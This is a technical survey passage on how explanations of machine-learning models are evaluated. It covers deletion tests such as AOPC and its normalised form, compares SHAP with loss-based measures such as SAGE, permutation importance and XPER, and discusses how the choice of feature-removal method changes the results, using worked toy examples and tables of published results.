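The score counts a fall in probability as positive and a rise as negative, whereas all three aggregation functions ignore signs. Suppose the classifier gives a review a 0.70 probability of being a complaint, and deleting "love" raises this to 0.90. Because "love" has a large effect, a ranking by absolute scores should place it near the top. But deleting it adds −0.20 to the sum, which lowers the ranking's score even though the placement is correct. It would be better to test such rankings by the size of each change, regardless of direction.

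The direction of the change can also depend on which output the test measures. Classifiers usually compute a raw score for each class and then convert the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues show in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* that a feature can raise a class's raw score but lower its probability, if it raises the scores of other classes by more. For example, if a text without a certain word scores 2 for "complaint" and 0 for "praise", the probability of a complaint is 0.88. If adding the word raises the scores to 3 and 2, the probability falls to 0.73. Deleting the word would then support a ranking that puts it near the top if the test measures the raw score for "complaint", but count against that ranking if the test measures the probability.

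### Deleting a fixed list of words

The procedure of van der Linden and colleagues deletes K words from every document, so the words it deletes differ between documents. Mor and colleagues wanted to evaluate a short list of words that a user would actually see, so they deleted that list everywhere. For a class c, let w₁, …, w_k be the top k words of the ranking. They remove every occurrence of w₁ from all the documents that the model put in class c, then every occurrence of w₂, and so on:

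$$\text{AOPC}^k(c) = \frac{1}{k+1}\;\underset{d}{\text{avg}}\;\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left[\hat f(d,c) - \hat f(d^{\,i},c)\right]$$

Here f̂(d, c) is the probability of class c for document d, and dⁱ is the document without the first i words on the list. A document that contains none of those words stays the same and contributes zero, so a list can get a high score only if many documents contain at least one of its words.

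This change is enough to reverse the result, as the earlier example shows. Leaving other words aside, suppose 1,000 reviews all contain "the", ten of them also contain "refund", and one of the others contains "heirloom". Deleting a word lowers the probability by its local score, which is 0.01 for "the", 0.40 for "refund" and 0.60 for "heirloom". The table gives the average fall in probability after one deletion.

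| Ranking | Top word in each document | Same top word everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| the, refund, heirloom | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| heirloom, refund, the | 0.0145 | 0.0006 |
| refund, heirloom, the | 0.0145 | 0.0040 |

The ranking that starts with "the" comes last when the test deletes the highest-ranked word in each document, but first when it deletes a fixed list of words, because "the" has the largest total effect over the 1,000 reviews. LIME's rule ranks words by the sum of their absolute scores, so it tends to do better on the fixed-list test, and the average on the per-document test. Neither test puts the ranking that starts with "refund" alone in first place. The per-document test can't distinguish it from the ranking that starts with "heirloom", because no review contains both words.

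Mor and colleagues' results fit this pattern. They tested lists of 20 words on two sets of tweets labelled by sentiment and two sets of Amazon reviews labelled as spam or not, using DeBERTa, a larger and more recent language model than those in the 2019 experiment. The average came last among the aggregation functions. LIME's rule and the entropy-weighted rule did about as well as Mor and colleagues' own rule, which corrects for mistaken anchors. They found the same with the language model BERT and with logistic regression, a linear classifier. The new test is probably not the only reason the average fell from one of the best rules to the worst, because Mor and colleagues also used different data and models, and took their local explanations from Anchor instead of LIME.

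They preferred their own rule because its lists contained fewer uninformative words, though they acknowledged that the fixed-list score didn't reflect this advantage. The score was also insensitive to some changes in the lists. When they sped up the calculation, the new lists generally shared only about 80% of their words with the old ones but often scored about as well.

Mor and colleagues also tested adding words to documents instead of deleting them. They wrote short sentences containing a highly ranked word and added them to every document with the opposite label. Adding "I was a bit disappointed with this game's performance" to toy reviews lowered the classifier's accuracy by 32%, compared with 2% when "unsatisfied" replaced "disappointed". For one class of coronavirus tweets, "I bought hand sanitizers" lowered it by 44%, compared with 2% without "hand". These differences between sentences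 with nearly the same meaning suggest that the model responds to the particular words on the list. But Mor and colleagues tested only a handful of handwritten sentences and did not try the top words of the other rankings, so the experiment doesn't show that their rule finds such words better than the others do.

They also compared their rule with a baseline that is harder to beat than random deletion. This baseline ignores the local explanations and ranks each word by the share of documents containing it that the model assigns to class c. Their rule scored higher overall, which is stronger evidence that the explanations add information than beating random deletion would be, because counting alone already finds many words associated with a class.

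### How high can the score go?

An AOPC of 0.25 means the probability fell by 0.25 on average, but whether that is good depends on the largest average drop that any order of deletion could have produced. Samek and colleagues found that the score for an image classifier tracked the network's accuracy during training, and suggested using it to judge networks without labels. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) treat this kind of dependence on the model as a problem. If the score varies with the model, a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better explanation.

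They demonstrate this with four small models that take four yes-or-no features. Each model outputs 1 when every feature is present and 0 when none is. The test deletes all four features one by one and averages the resulting falls in output. Trying every deletion order gives the lowest and highest possible scores.

| Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄ | 0.50 | 0.75 |
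| 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄ | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 0.7(x₁ or x₂) + 0.3(x₃ or x₄) | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| 0.7(x₁ and x₂) + 0.3(x₃ and x₄) | 0.65 | 0.925 |

The first two models are linear, so the correct ranking follows the weights. This ranking scores 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, because the second relies mostly on one feature and its output drops sharply when that feature is removed. The other two models contain interactions. When a pair of features is joined by "or", the output falls only after both are removed, but when they are joined by "and", it falls as soon as either is removed.

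Normalised AOPC puts each score on a scale from the worst possible order to the best:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}{\text{AOPC}_{\max} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

A raw score of 0.70 becomes 0.80 for the first model and 0.64 for the second. For the "and" model it becomes only 0.18, close to the score for the worst possible order. The "or" model can't reach a raw score of 0.70.

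Real models differ in the same way. Edin and colleagues computed the limits for short restaurant reviews, and the highest possible score averaged about 0.3 for one language model and about 0.8 for another. They also compared raw and normalised scores for twelve models and eight local explanation methods on five datasets. When they deleted the highest-scoring words first, the rank correlation between the models' raw and normalised orders ranged from 0.25 to 0.93, where 1 means an identical order. For explanation methods applied to the same model, it ranged from 0.81 to 0.99. Normalising can therefore change the order of models a lot, but it mostly preserves the order of explanation methods within one model. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies in leading venues that had compared raw scores across models.

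This suggests that the 2019 comparison of aggregation functions, which ranked them separately for each model, would probably hold after normalisation. However, the heights of the curves for the LSTM and the convolutional network are not comparable. Comparing models in this way requires normalised scores. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) reports them for six language models, but it uses only seven prompts.

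Finding the limits takes a lot of computation. The words in a ten-word document can be deleted in about 3.6 million different orders, so Edin and colleagues usually used a beam search, which extends only the most promising partial orders at each step. Keeping five partial orders was enough for most datasets, and a text with 100 features took about a minute on a powerful graphics processor. One collection of news articles needed 1,000 partial orders, perhaps because some words affected the prediction only in combination. If the search misses the best order, the estimated upper limit is too low and the normalised score is too high.

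The limits come from the best order for each document separately, so even the best global ranking can have an average normalised score below 1. Suppose "base" matters more than "power" in posts about baseball and less in posts about electronics. A global ranking must put the two words in the same order everywhere, so it will use the wrong order for some posts that contain both. A low score could therefore mean that the aggregation function is poor, or that no single ranking can describe the model well.

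The original probability also limits the score. If the predicted class starts with a probability of 0.50, that probability can fall by at most 0.50, while one that starts at 0.95 can fall almost twice as far. Confident predictions can therefore dominate the average over documents. Cai and colleagues point to a different normalisation that reduces the influence of the original confidence without requiring a search for the best order.

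### Interactions and the choice of test

Normalisation puts the score on a common scale, but the score still measures the effect of deleting features in sequence. When features interact, that effect can be a poor guide to which ones the model uses. Suppose a classifier's output for "complaint" is 0.6 if a review contains "refund" or "reimburse", plus 0.4 if it contains "broken". For a review with all three words, the output is 1. Deleting only "refund" or only "reimburse" doesn't change the output, because the other word is still there.

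Deleting "broken" first, then the other two, gives total falls of 0.4, 0.4 and 1. Deleting "broken" last gives total falls of 0, 0.6 and 1. The first order scores 0.45 on global AOPC and the second scores 0.40. But the second causes a larger fall after two deletions, so no single order is best at every step.

In the same review, which word counts as most important depends on whether the tester deletes words or keeps them. Deleting each word on its own lowers the output most for "broken". Keeping only one word gives the highest output for "refund" or "reimburse" (0.6 for either, compared with 0.4 for "broken"). In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that these two criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Each can also disagree with a third criterion, which compares the changes predicted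 by the attribution scores with the actual changes. They conclude that choosing between the criteria is not a neutral technical decision and needs its own justification.

Some evaluations therefore run the test in both directions. *DocXEval* (2026), which evaluates explanations of models that process documents, deletes features from the top of the ranking, from the bottom and in random order, and reports the area between the top-first and bottom-first curves. If the ranking is good, the first curve should fall quickly and the second slowly. A wide gap between them is better evidence than one steep curve, which could come from a model whose predictions collapse after almost any deletion. Even then, part of the fall may occur because text with missing words is unusual, not because the model lost those particular words.

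Another objection is that a removal test is itself a way of explaining a model. Searching for the highest possible AOPC ranks the features in each document, and no explanation method can score higher on the test than that ranking. Edin and colleagues mention earlier critics who argued that such tests may therefore measure how similar two explanation methods are rather than whether either is faithful.

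Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, trained a neural network to produce image explanations that score well on such a test. Their version adds features to an empty image, most important first, and measures how quickly the original output returns. They proved that the order with the best score also gives the best set of features of every size, as long as the best set of n features is always part of the best set of n + 1, which may not hold when features interact.

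On average, the method beat existing ones on the scores it was trained to improve, which is unsurprising and isn't independent evidence that its explanations are faithful. More persuasively, it also did well on measures it was not trained on, including how little an explanation changes when the image changes slightly. It also passed a check that an explanation changes when someone randomises the model's parameters, as it should if it depends on what the model has learned.

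## Does the ranking describe performance as well as predictions?

Neither AOPC nor mean absolute SHAP uses the true labels, so both can favour a feature that changes the predictions but makes them less accurate. A ranking that correctly describes how features affect predictions can therefore misrepresent how they affect performance.

### A feature that only adds error

Suppose the outcome is Y = x₁ + ε, where ε is random noise with variance σ², and the model is f = x₁ + x₂. Both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and are independent of each other and of the noise. The model has learned the effect of x₁ correctly, but it gives the same weight to x₂, which is unrelated to the outcome. This can happen when a model fits chance patterns in a small training set.

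Because the model is linear and its features are independent, their SHAP scores are x₁ and x₂. Both features are standard normal, so each has a mean absolute SHAP of √(2/π), or about 0.80. This correctly describes how much each feature affects the predictions.

To describe performance, we need the squared error with each set of features available. A missing feature contributes its average, which is 0.

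| Features available | Prediction | Error | Average squared error | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | x₁ + ε | 1 + σ² | 0 |
| x₁ | x₁ | ε | σ² | 1 |
| x₂ | x₂ | x₁ − x₂ + ε | 2 + σ² | −1 |
| Both | x₁ + x₂ | ε − x₂ | 1 + σ² | 0 |

Applying the Shapley formula to the last column gives:

- x₁: ½[(1 − 0) + (0 − (−1))] = 1
- x₂: ½[(−1 − 0) + (0 − 1)] = −1

The scores sum to zero because the full model is no more accurate than predicting 0 for everyone. Mean absolute SHAP ranks the feature that helps and the one that cancels its benefit equally. If the weight on x₂ were 1.1 instead of 1, the harmful feature would rank first.

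### Explaining the loss instead of the prediction

Covert and colleagues turned this calculation into a general method called SAGE (Shapley additive global importance). It starts from a restricted model, which is the average prediction given only the features in a set S:

$$f_S(x_S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$$

This definition uses conditional replacement, though in their experiments they used marginal replacement because it is easier. With ℓ for the loss, the predictive power of S is the improvement over the average prediction:

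$$v_f(S) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f_\varnothing, Y)] - \mathbb{E}[\ell(f_S(X_S), Y)]$$

SAGE values are the Shapley values of v_f. They add up to the whole model's predictive power, and a negative value means the feature increases the loss on average. In the toy income model, if the true incomes match the predictions, the SAGE values are 112.5 for the degree and 37.5 for full-time work. If everyone actually earns 30, the values are −112.5 and −37.5.

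SAGE is also a global explanation built from local ones. For a single example with features x and label y, the reduction in loss is ℓ(f_∅, y) − ℓ(f_S(x_S), y), and its Shapley values form a local explanation of the model's error on that example. The Shapley formula only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, so averaging over examples before or after applying it gives the same result. SAGE values are therefore the average of these local scores, as Goldwasser and Hooker point out.

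For example, a person with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2 and no noise has y = 1. The average prediction of 0 has a squared error of 1. Using x₁ alone reduces the error to 0, using x₂ alone leaves it at 1, and using both gives a prediction of 3 and an error of 4. The local scores are −1 for x₁ and −2 for x₂. The informative feature, x₁, has a negative score because x₂ alone already makes the prediction too high, and adding x₁ raises it further. If x₂ were −1, the scores would be +2 and −2. Over the whole population, the scores average +1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂.

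The aggregation function averages the scores without removing their signs. Unlike ordinary SHAP scores, these scores don't generally cancel out, and the sign of the average shows whether a feature helps or hurts performance.

Computing a separate explanation for every example is slow. Covert and colleagues instead draw a random labelled example and a random order of the features, reveal the features one at a time, and credit each with the resulting fall in the loss. Averaging many draws gives the SAGE values directly. Computing the same values from local explanations took 100 to 10,000 times as many model runs. *xplainfi* (2026), a package for the statistical language R, uses the same sampling scheme.

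Some versions of SAGE do not use labels. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) defines the loss as the squared difference between the restricted model's output and the full model's output. In the example above, this gives +1 for both x₁ and x₂, so it measures prediction importance and cannot show that x₂ harms performance. Covert and colleagues show that, with squared loss, the versions with and without labels agree only if the model predicts the true average outcome for every input.

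SAGE and mean absolute SHAP can rank features differently even for a perfect model. Suppose such a model adds the effects of two independent features. Feature A raises the prediction by 1 for half of the people and lowers it by 1 for the rest, while feature B raises it by 5 for one person in ten and has no effect on the rest. B's average effect is 0.5, so its SHAP scores are +4.5 and −0.5. Mean absolute SHAP is 1 for A and 0.9 for B. Under squared loss, SAGE is the variance of these scores, which is 1 for A and 2.25 for B. SAGE ranks B higher because squared loss penalises large errors heavily, and B prevents a few large errors.

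### Permutation importance and XPER

Permutation importance is a simpler measure. It is the increase in error after shuffling one feature's values. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025), a study of cooperation in groups, measures it on held-out data, shuffling each feature 30 times to see how much the result varies.

*Measuring the Driving Forces of Predictive Performance* (Hué, Hurlin and colleagues, 2023) introduces XPER (eXplainable PERformance). Like SAGE, XPER uses Shapley values, but it can divide any common performance measure, including accuracy, among the features. When a feature is missing, SAGE averages the predictions over its possible values and then computes the loss, whereas XPER computes the loss for each value and then averages the losses. With no features available, XPER in effect gives each person somebody else's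 prediction.

The difference matters in the x₁ and x₂ example:

| Measure | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| SAGE with the model's output in place of the label | 1 | 1 |
| SAGE | 1 | −1 |
| Permutation importance | 2 | 0 |
| XPER for squared error | 2 | 0 |

Shuffling x₂ replaces one set of irrelevant values with another, so the error stays at 1 + σ² and permutation importance is zero. Replacing x₂ with its average removes the irrelevant variation and lowers the error, so SAGE is negative. A permutation importance of zero shows only that the model predicts no better with the feature's true values than with shuffled ones. *Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI* (Främling, 2023) interprets an unchanged error after shuffling as a sign that the model ignored the feature, but this model depends on x₂ as much as on x₁.

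Hué and colleagues applied XPER to a model that predicted defaults on car loans from ten features of 7,440 loans. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the model predicts a higher risk for a random defaulter than for a random non-defaulter. Guessing gives 0.5, and the model reached 0.752 on test data. XPER attributed about 40% of the gain over guessing to the size of the loan and 18% to how long the borrower had been in the same job. Loan size made up only about 28% of the total mean absolute SHAP, while the price of the car had more than twice the share it had under XPER.

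The performance measures also differed from each other, so this doesn't prove that SHAP was wrong about those features' effect on performance. Permutation importance gave job tenure half the share that XPER did, and the car's price twice the share. It gave almost nothing to the borrower's age, home ownership and monthly payment.

### What should the scores add up to?

Covert and colleagues explain such disagreements with the idea of an additive importance measure. This is any method whose scores φᵢ, when summed over a set of features, approximate that set's predictive power:

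$$u(S) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i \approx V(S)$$

V(S) is how much the best possible model using only the features in S would improve on the best constant guess. SAGE approximates it with v_f(S), the improvement that the existing model achieves with those features. When features overlap or interact, no single set of scores can match V(S) for every S, so each method must match some sets better than others. Permutation importance and feature ablation, which retrains the model without one feature, measure how much performance is lost when one feature is removed from the full set. Univariate predictors, which are models trained on a single feature, measure what that feature contributes alone. Shapley values are a compromise across all the sets, found by weighted least squares.

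An example from Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, shows how far these can differ. Let Y = ZW + ε, where Z and W are independent standard normal features, and let Q be a third feature that has no effect of its own but is correlated with Z. With a correlation of 0.8, the best possible reductions in squared error give these scores:

| Measure | Z | W | Q |
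|---|---|---|---|
| Feature alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss from leaving the feature out | 0.36 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value over all sets | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.11 |

No feature is useful alone, because the sign of Z's effect depends on W and vice versa. Leaving out Z reduces performance by only 0.36 because Q partly replaces it. Q's Shapley value reflects its usefulness as a substitute, even though the best model, f = ZW, doesn't use Q.

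*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) treats this credit as a flaw in SAGE, because removing Q from the model wouldn't reduce its performance. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen say the credit is not an error if the aim is to share credit among features that carry the same information. Each view makes sense for a different purpose. A researcher deciding what to measure when Z is unavailable would want to know about Q, but an auditor checking which inputs the model uses could be misled by the credit. Marginal replacement gives Q a score of zero.

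### The retraining test

If SAGE values are good additive scores, their sum over a set of features should indicate how well a model can perform with that set. Covert and colleagues tested this on five datasets. For each dataset, they drew 5,000 random sets of features (1,500 for the MNIST images of handwritten digits) and trained a new model on every set. They then correlated the total importance of the features in each set with the performance of the model trained on it. The BRCA dataset is used to classify breast cancers from the activity of 50 genes. "Mean importance" replaces one feature with its average and measures the increase in loss.

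| Method | Bank marketing | Bike demand | Credit quality | BRCA | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 0.9937 | 0.9815 | 0.9565 | 0.8611 | 0.4868 |
| Permutation importance | 0.9918 | 0.9798 | 0.9571 | 0.8581 | 0.4855 |
| Univariate predictors | 0.9666 | 0.9587 | 0.9542 | 0.8718 | 0.4865 |
| Feature ablation | 0.9779 | 0.9651 | 0.2621 | −0.0371 | −0.4536 |
| Mean importance | – | 0.9798 | – | 0.8490 | 0.4824 |

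SAGE had the highest correlation on three datasets and was close to the highest on the other two. But its correlation was never more than 0.003 away from that of permutation importance, which is much easier to compute, and the table gives no margins of error. Feature ablation failed on datasets with many features, since retraining without one gene or pixel hardly changes the loss.

A high correlation can also come partly from the size of the sets. The random sets varied in size, and larger sets usually give both a larger total score and a better model, so giving every feature the same score would also produce a positive correlation. Covert and colleagues did not include that baseline, so it is hard to tell how much of the 0.99 correlation comes from differences between the features' scores.

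Retraining also changes what the test measures. In the x₁ and x₂ example, a retrained model would learn to ignore x₂, so the largest possible reductions in loss using no features, x₁, x₂ and both are 0, 1, 0 and 1. The summed SAGE values for these sets are 0, 1, −1 and 0, and the summed mean absolute SHAP values are 0, 0.8, 0.8 and 1.6. If the four sets count equally, both have a correlation of 0.71 with the reductions. Detecting that x₂ harms the existing model doesn't give SAGE a higher correlation than SHAP, because retraining removes that harm. Permutation importance, with sums of 0, 2, 0 and 2, has a correlation of 1.

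A second experiment retrained MNIST models on only the highest- or lowest-ranked pixels. SAGE was best at finding pixels that produced an accurate model, while univariate predictors were best at finding useless ones.

SAGE values can mislead about the data if the model is poor, and averaging them over several models doesn't necessarily help. Suppose one training run produces x₁ + x₂ and another produces x₁ − x₂. SAGE gives x₂ a score of −1 in both, so the average is also −1. If we average the predictions instead, x₂ cancels out, leaving x₁, the correct model, in which x₂ scores 0. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) found the same advantage in simulations with random forests and neural networks, where computing SAGE for the combined model gave more accurate scores than averaging its members' scores and better separated relevant from irrelevant features. The combined model's scores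 are better for studying the data, but someone auditing one of the two original models needs to know that x₂ scores −1 in that model.

### Evidence on averaged local scores

Covert and colleagues discuss mean absolute SHAP in their paper but did not include it among the baselines in the retraining test, so their results don't show how well it would have done. Several other studies compare averaged local scores with performance, but none repeats that test.

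*Learning to Maximize Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2023) comes closest to testing this. It ranked features for neural networks by SAGE, by permutation importance, and by aggregated scores from two local methods, Integrated Gradients and DeepLift. It then measured AUC, in per cent, with only the top one to ten features available, and averaged the results across those feature counts.

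| Task | Integrated Gradients | DeepLift | Permutation importance | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 82.8 | 90.2 | 85.6 | 89.7 |
| Particle identification | 89.1 | 88.6 | 92.2 | 92.6 |
| Diabetes | 88.9 | 95.4 | 95.5 | 95.4 |
| Bleeding risk | 66.7 | 67.8 | 68.9 | 71.3 |
| Need for breathing support | 81.1 | 76.1 | 81.6 | 82.9 |
| Response to fluids | 79.9 | 77.0 | 81.4 | 83.3 |

SAGE clearly beat both aggregated local methods on four tasks. DeepLift matched it on diabetes and was slightly ahead on spam, where the confidence intervals overlapped. This suggests that rankings based on predictions often select weaker features, though neither local method is SHAP. Sarpong and Commey also caution that choosing a set of features is a separate decision from scoring them individually, so even correct performance scores may lead to a poor set.

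Two simulation studies did include averaged SHAP scores. In *Comparing interpretability and explainability for feature selection* (2021), three of six features had no relation to the target. SHAP identified the most important feature but also gave substantial scores to the three irrelevant ones. With more noise in the data, it barely separated them from two features that did matter. The model was built with XGBoost, a tree-based method whose own importance measure also gave weight to the irrelevant features, so the SHAP scores may have described the model correctly, as they do for x₂.

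*Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (2023) compared how well many methods separated relevant from irrelevant features when the features were correlated. Both averaged Shapley scores and SAGE, which bases its scores on loss, did poorly. Using loss therefore doesn't solve the problem of correlated features.

By contrast, *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) reported that combining SHAP scores over a dataset detected true dependences in the data better than older importance measures for tree models. This is compatible with the other results, because mean absolute SHAP can be a better guide to the data than older measures and still give high scores to features that a model has fitted to noise.

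### Finding broken features

Loss-based scores are most clearly useful for finding out why a model has become less accurate. Covert and colleagues tested this with the bank marketing model on three versions of the test data, each with one feature encoded wrongly. In one version the month was a month too late, and in the other two the length of a phone call was in seconds or hours instead of minutes. Accuracy fell in all three. The SAGE value for the month was much lower than on correct data, and the errors in call length were also visible in that feature's SAGE values.

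This kind of error can leave mean absolute SHAP unchanged. Suppose the model is f = x₁, the outcome is x₁ + ε, and a software fault reverses the sign of x₁. Every SHAP score changes sign, but the mean absolute value stays at 0.80. The squared error rises from σ² to 4 + σ², and the SAGE value falls from 1 to −3.

Lundberg and colleagues had already used Shapley values of the loss to monitor a model that predicted how long hospital procedures would take. They trained it on one year of records and followed it through the next three. Two-thirds of the way through the data, they deliberately swapped the codes of two operating rooms. The swap wasn't visible in the model's overall loss, but the loss-based score for one of the rooms changed sharply when the swap began. A spike in the score for general anaesthesia also led them to a temporary fault in the hospital's records that they hadn't known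 about. The feature for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, lowered the loss at first but later increased it, because new technology and staffing changed how long treating the disorder took.

For models that keep learning as data arrive, Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2023), in *iSAGE*, update the scores with each new labelled example:

$$\hat\phi_t(i) = (1-\alpha)\,\hat\phi_{t-1}(i) + \alpha\,\Delta_t(i)$$

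Δ_t(i) is the fall in loss when feature i is revealed for the newest example, and α sets how quickly older examples lose weight in the score. A score computed once from all past data could be wrong after a change because it mixes the old relationship with the new.

All of these methods need true labels, and some labels take a long time to arrive. A hospital knows how long a procedure took as soon as it ends, but a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower will default. Until then, the lender can compute only prediction importance. The labels should also come from data that the model was not trained on, because if the model has fitted noise in a feature, that feature will appear to improve performance on the training data. The car loan model had an AUC of 0.897 on its training data and 0.752 on the test data.

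The need for labels also limits how scores for individuals can be used. Hué and colleagues split borrowers into two groups, putting those with similar XPER scores together, and trained a separate model for each group. This raised the test AUC from 0.752 to 0.912, while grouping borrowers by their features instead gave 0.744. But a borrower's XPER scores depend on whether that borrower defaulted, and the default rate was 13% in one group and 52% in the other. A bank could get the same improvement only if it could assign new applicants to the right group without knowing whether they will repay.

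## How does the way a feature is removed affect the verdict?

Permutation importance and SAGE gave the harmful feature x₂ different scores because permutation importance shuffled its values and SAGE replaced them with their average. Every removal test involves a similar choice. A tester can insert a fixed value, use marginal or conditional replacement, or train a new model without the feature, and the results can contradict each other.

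### One weight in two columns

Suppose a hospital records each patient's weight twice, in kilograms and in pounds. After rescaling to mean 0 and variance 1, the two columns, x₁ and x₂, are identical. The outcome is y = x₁ + ε, where ε is random noise, and the model is f = x₁, which does not use x₂. The table shows how much each kind of removal raises the average squared error.

| Method of removal | x₁ | x₂ | Both |
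|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed value (the average, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Marginal replacement | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Conditional replacement | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Retraining | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With a fixed value, the result depends on which value is chosen. Putting in 5 for everyone instead of 0 would raise the error by 26. Marginal replacement gives each patient another patient's weight. Conditional replacement draws a value of x₁ that is plausible given x₂, and the only plausible value is the original one, so nothing changes. Retraining without x₁ produces a model that uses x₂ instead and is just as accurate.

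Fixed-value and marginal replacement show that this model depends on x₁. Conditional replacement and retraining show that x₁ contains no information that x₂ lacks. Both findings are correct, but someone who took the zeros to describe the model would wrongly conclude that it ignores the patient's weight.

The same choice also affects the explanation. SHAP with marginal replacement gives x₁ a mean absolute score of 0.80 and x₂ a score of 0. With conditional replacement, each column gets 0.40, because either one is enough to work out the prediction. Covert and Lee (2022) warn in *Evaluating XAI*, a university lecture, that a test tends to favour explanations that remove features in the same way as the test does. For example, SHAP computed with zeros for missing features beats SHAP computed with marginal replacement when the test also uses zeros.

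### Credit for a feature that the model does not use

An unused feature can get credit if it is correlated with a feature that is used, like Q in the earlier example with Z and W. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* gives a simpler case, in which two features, A and B, have a correlation of 0.6 and the outcome depends only on A. SAGE still gave B some importance.

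The arithmetic is short if the outcome equals A and A has variance 1. Knowing A removes all of the squared error, which is 1. Knowing only B removes 0.6² = 0.36 of it. The Shapley formula then gives:

- A: ½[1 + (1 − 0.36)] = 0.82
- B: ½[0.36 + 0] = 0.18

The paper proposes that a feature should score zero exactly when it adds no information about the outcome beyond the other features. For the best possible model, replacing only B meets this requirement with a fixed value, marginal replacement or conditional replacement. Shapley values with conditional replacement do not, because they also count B's contribution when A is unavailable.

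The paper also proves that, for squared loss and the best possible model, conditional replacement and retraining measure the same quantity, apart from a factor of two. For A this quantity is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, the part of A's variance that B cannot predict. It shrinks as the correlation grows, falling to 0.02 at a correlation of 0.99, although A's weight in the model is still 1. The paper assumes that no feature is an exact copy of another and suggests filtering out such copies beforehand.

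*Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) treats such low scores as substantial underestimates of importance. Whether they are too low depends on what the score is for. In a model of house prices, the number of rooms and the floor area contain much of the same information. Low scores for both are appropriate if the goal is to measure what each adds to the other, but misleading if the goal is to find useful predictors.

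### When the model meets a strange input

Shuffling x₁ in the hospital table creates patients who weigh 60 kilograms in one column and 200 pounds in the other. This contradiction doesn't affect the model f = x₁, but a more complicated model might respond to it in ways unrelated to any real patient. A large change after removal may then reflect only the off-distribution input.

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, found an extreme case in Boston Housing, a standard dataset of 506 records of house values. They trained a linear regression with interaction terms and shuffled one feature at a time. Shuffling ZN, the share of land zoned for large plots, raised the squared error by about 220, which made ZN appear to be the most important feature. The variance of the house values is 84, so the model with ZN shuffled did far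 worse than predicting the mean for every record would.

To avoid impossible combinations, Borgonovo and colleagues convert each feature to a normal distribution, predict it from the other features, and shuffle only the prediction errors. They add the shuffled errors to the predictions and convert the results back to the original scale. If the converted features are jointly normal, the new rows follow the same distribution as the real ones. With this method, the importance of ZN fell from 220 to 0.72, and the features for property tax and access to highways ranked highest.

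SHAP had the same problem with this regression. One house had a true value of 8.8 and a predicted value of 6.0, in thousands of dollars, but its score for property tax was 448. One of the predictions that went into that score was about −1,000. A random forest trained on the same data was much less affected, probably because its predictions are averages of house values in the training data and so cannot fall outside the range of those values.

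Conditional replacement requires an estimate of how the features depend on each other, and different estimates can give very different results. Borgonovo and colleagues also tried knockoffs, which are artificial features built to have the same correlations as the real ones, and ZN then scored 54 instead of 0.72. The samplers in *xplainfi* also involve trade-offs. One based on decision trees can handle a mixture of numbers and categories, while a more flexible one based on random forests takes more computation.

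### Does the input need to be realistic?

One defence of marginal replacement is that a removal test is meant to probe the model's mechanism, not the data, so an unrealistic input is no more of a problem than an unrealistic load in a test of a bridge. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) note in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* that Samek and colleagues replaced pixels with random noise partly to produce images unlike natural ones.

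A proof cited by Borgonovo and colleagues also supports this view. It shows that the average squared change in the prediction under marginal replacement is zero only if the model does not depend on the feature. Under conditional replacement, the change can be zero even when the model does depend on the feature, as the hospital example shows. This could matter if the hospital's software starts to record pounds incorrectly, because the two columns will then disagree and the staff will need to know which one the model uses.

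In the Boston regression, however, the defence applies to only part of the result. The score of 220 correctly shows that the model uses ZN, but its size comes mostly from combinations of feature values that do not occur. The size is therefore a poor measure of how much the predictions for real houses depend on ZN, even though a global ranking is based on such sizes.

The two views imply different right answers even in a simulation. Borgonovo and colleagues tested their method on a formula with ten features, five of which had a weight of 1. When two of those five had a correlation of 0.9, the researchers took the true importance to be 0.033 for each of the two and 0.176 for each of the other three. For someone interested in the mechanism, all five are equally important.

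### Choosing a fixed value

Replacing a feature with a fixed value avoids the need to model the data, but it can determine which explanation scores best. For the linear model f = 3x₁ + x₂ with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 5, setting a feature to zero changes the output by 3 for x₁ and 5 for x₂, so an explanation should rank x₂ first. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 instead changes the output by an average of 1.5 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂, so the explanation should rank x₁ first.

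Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, proved that this happens in general for linear models. When features are replaced with zeros, the best explanations use both the weights and the features' values, but when noise is added to the features, the best ones use only the weights. The choice of baseline, the value that replaces removed pixels, also considerably changed the ranking of more than 15 explanation methods for an image classifier.

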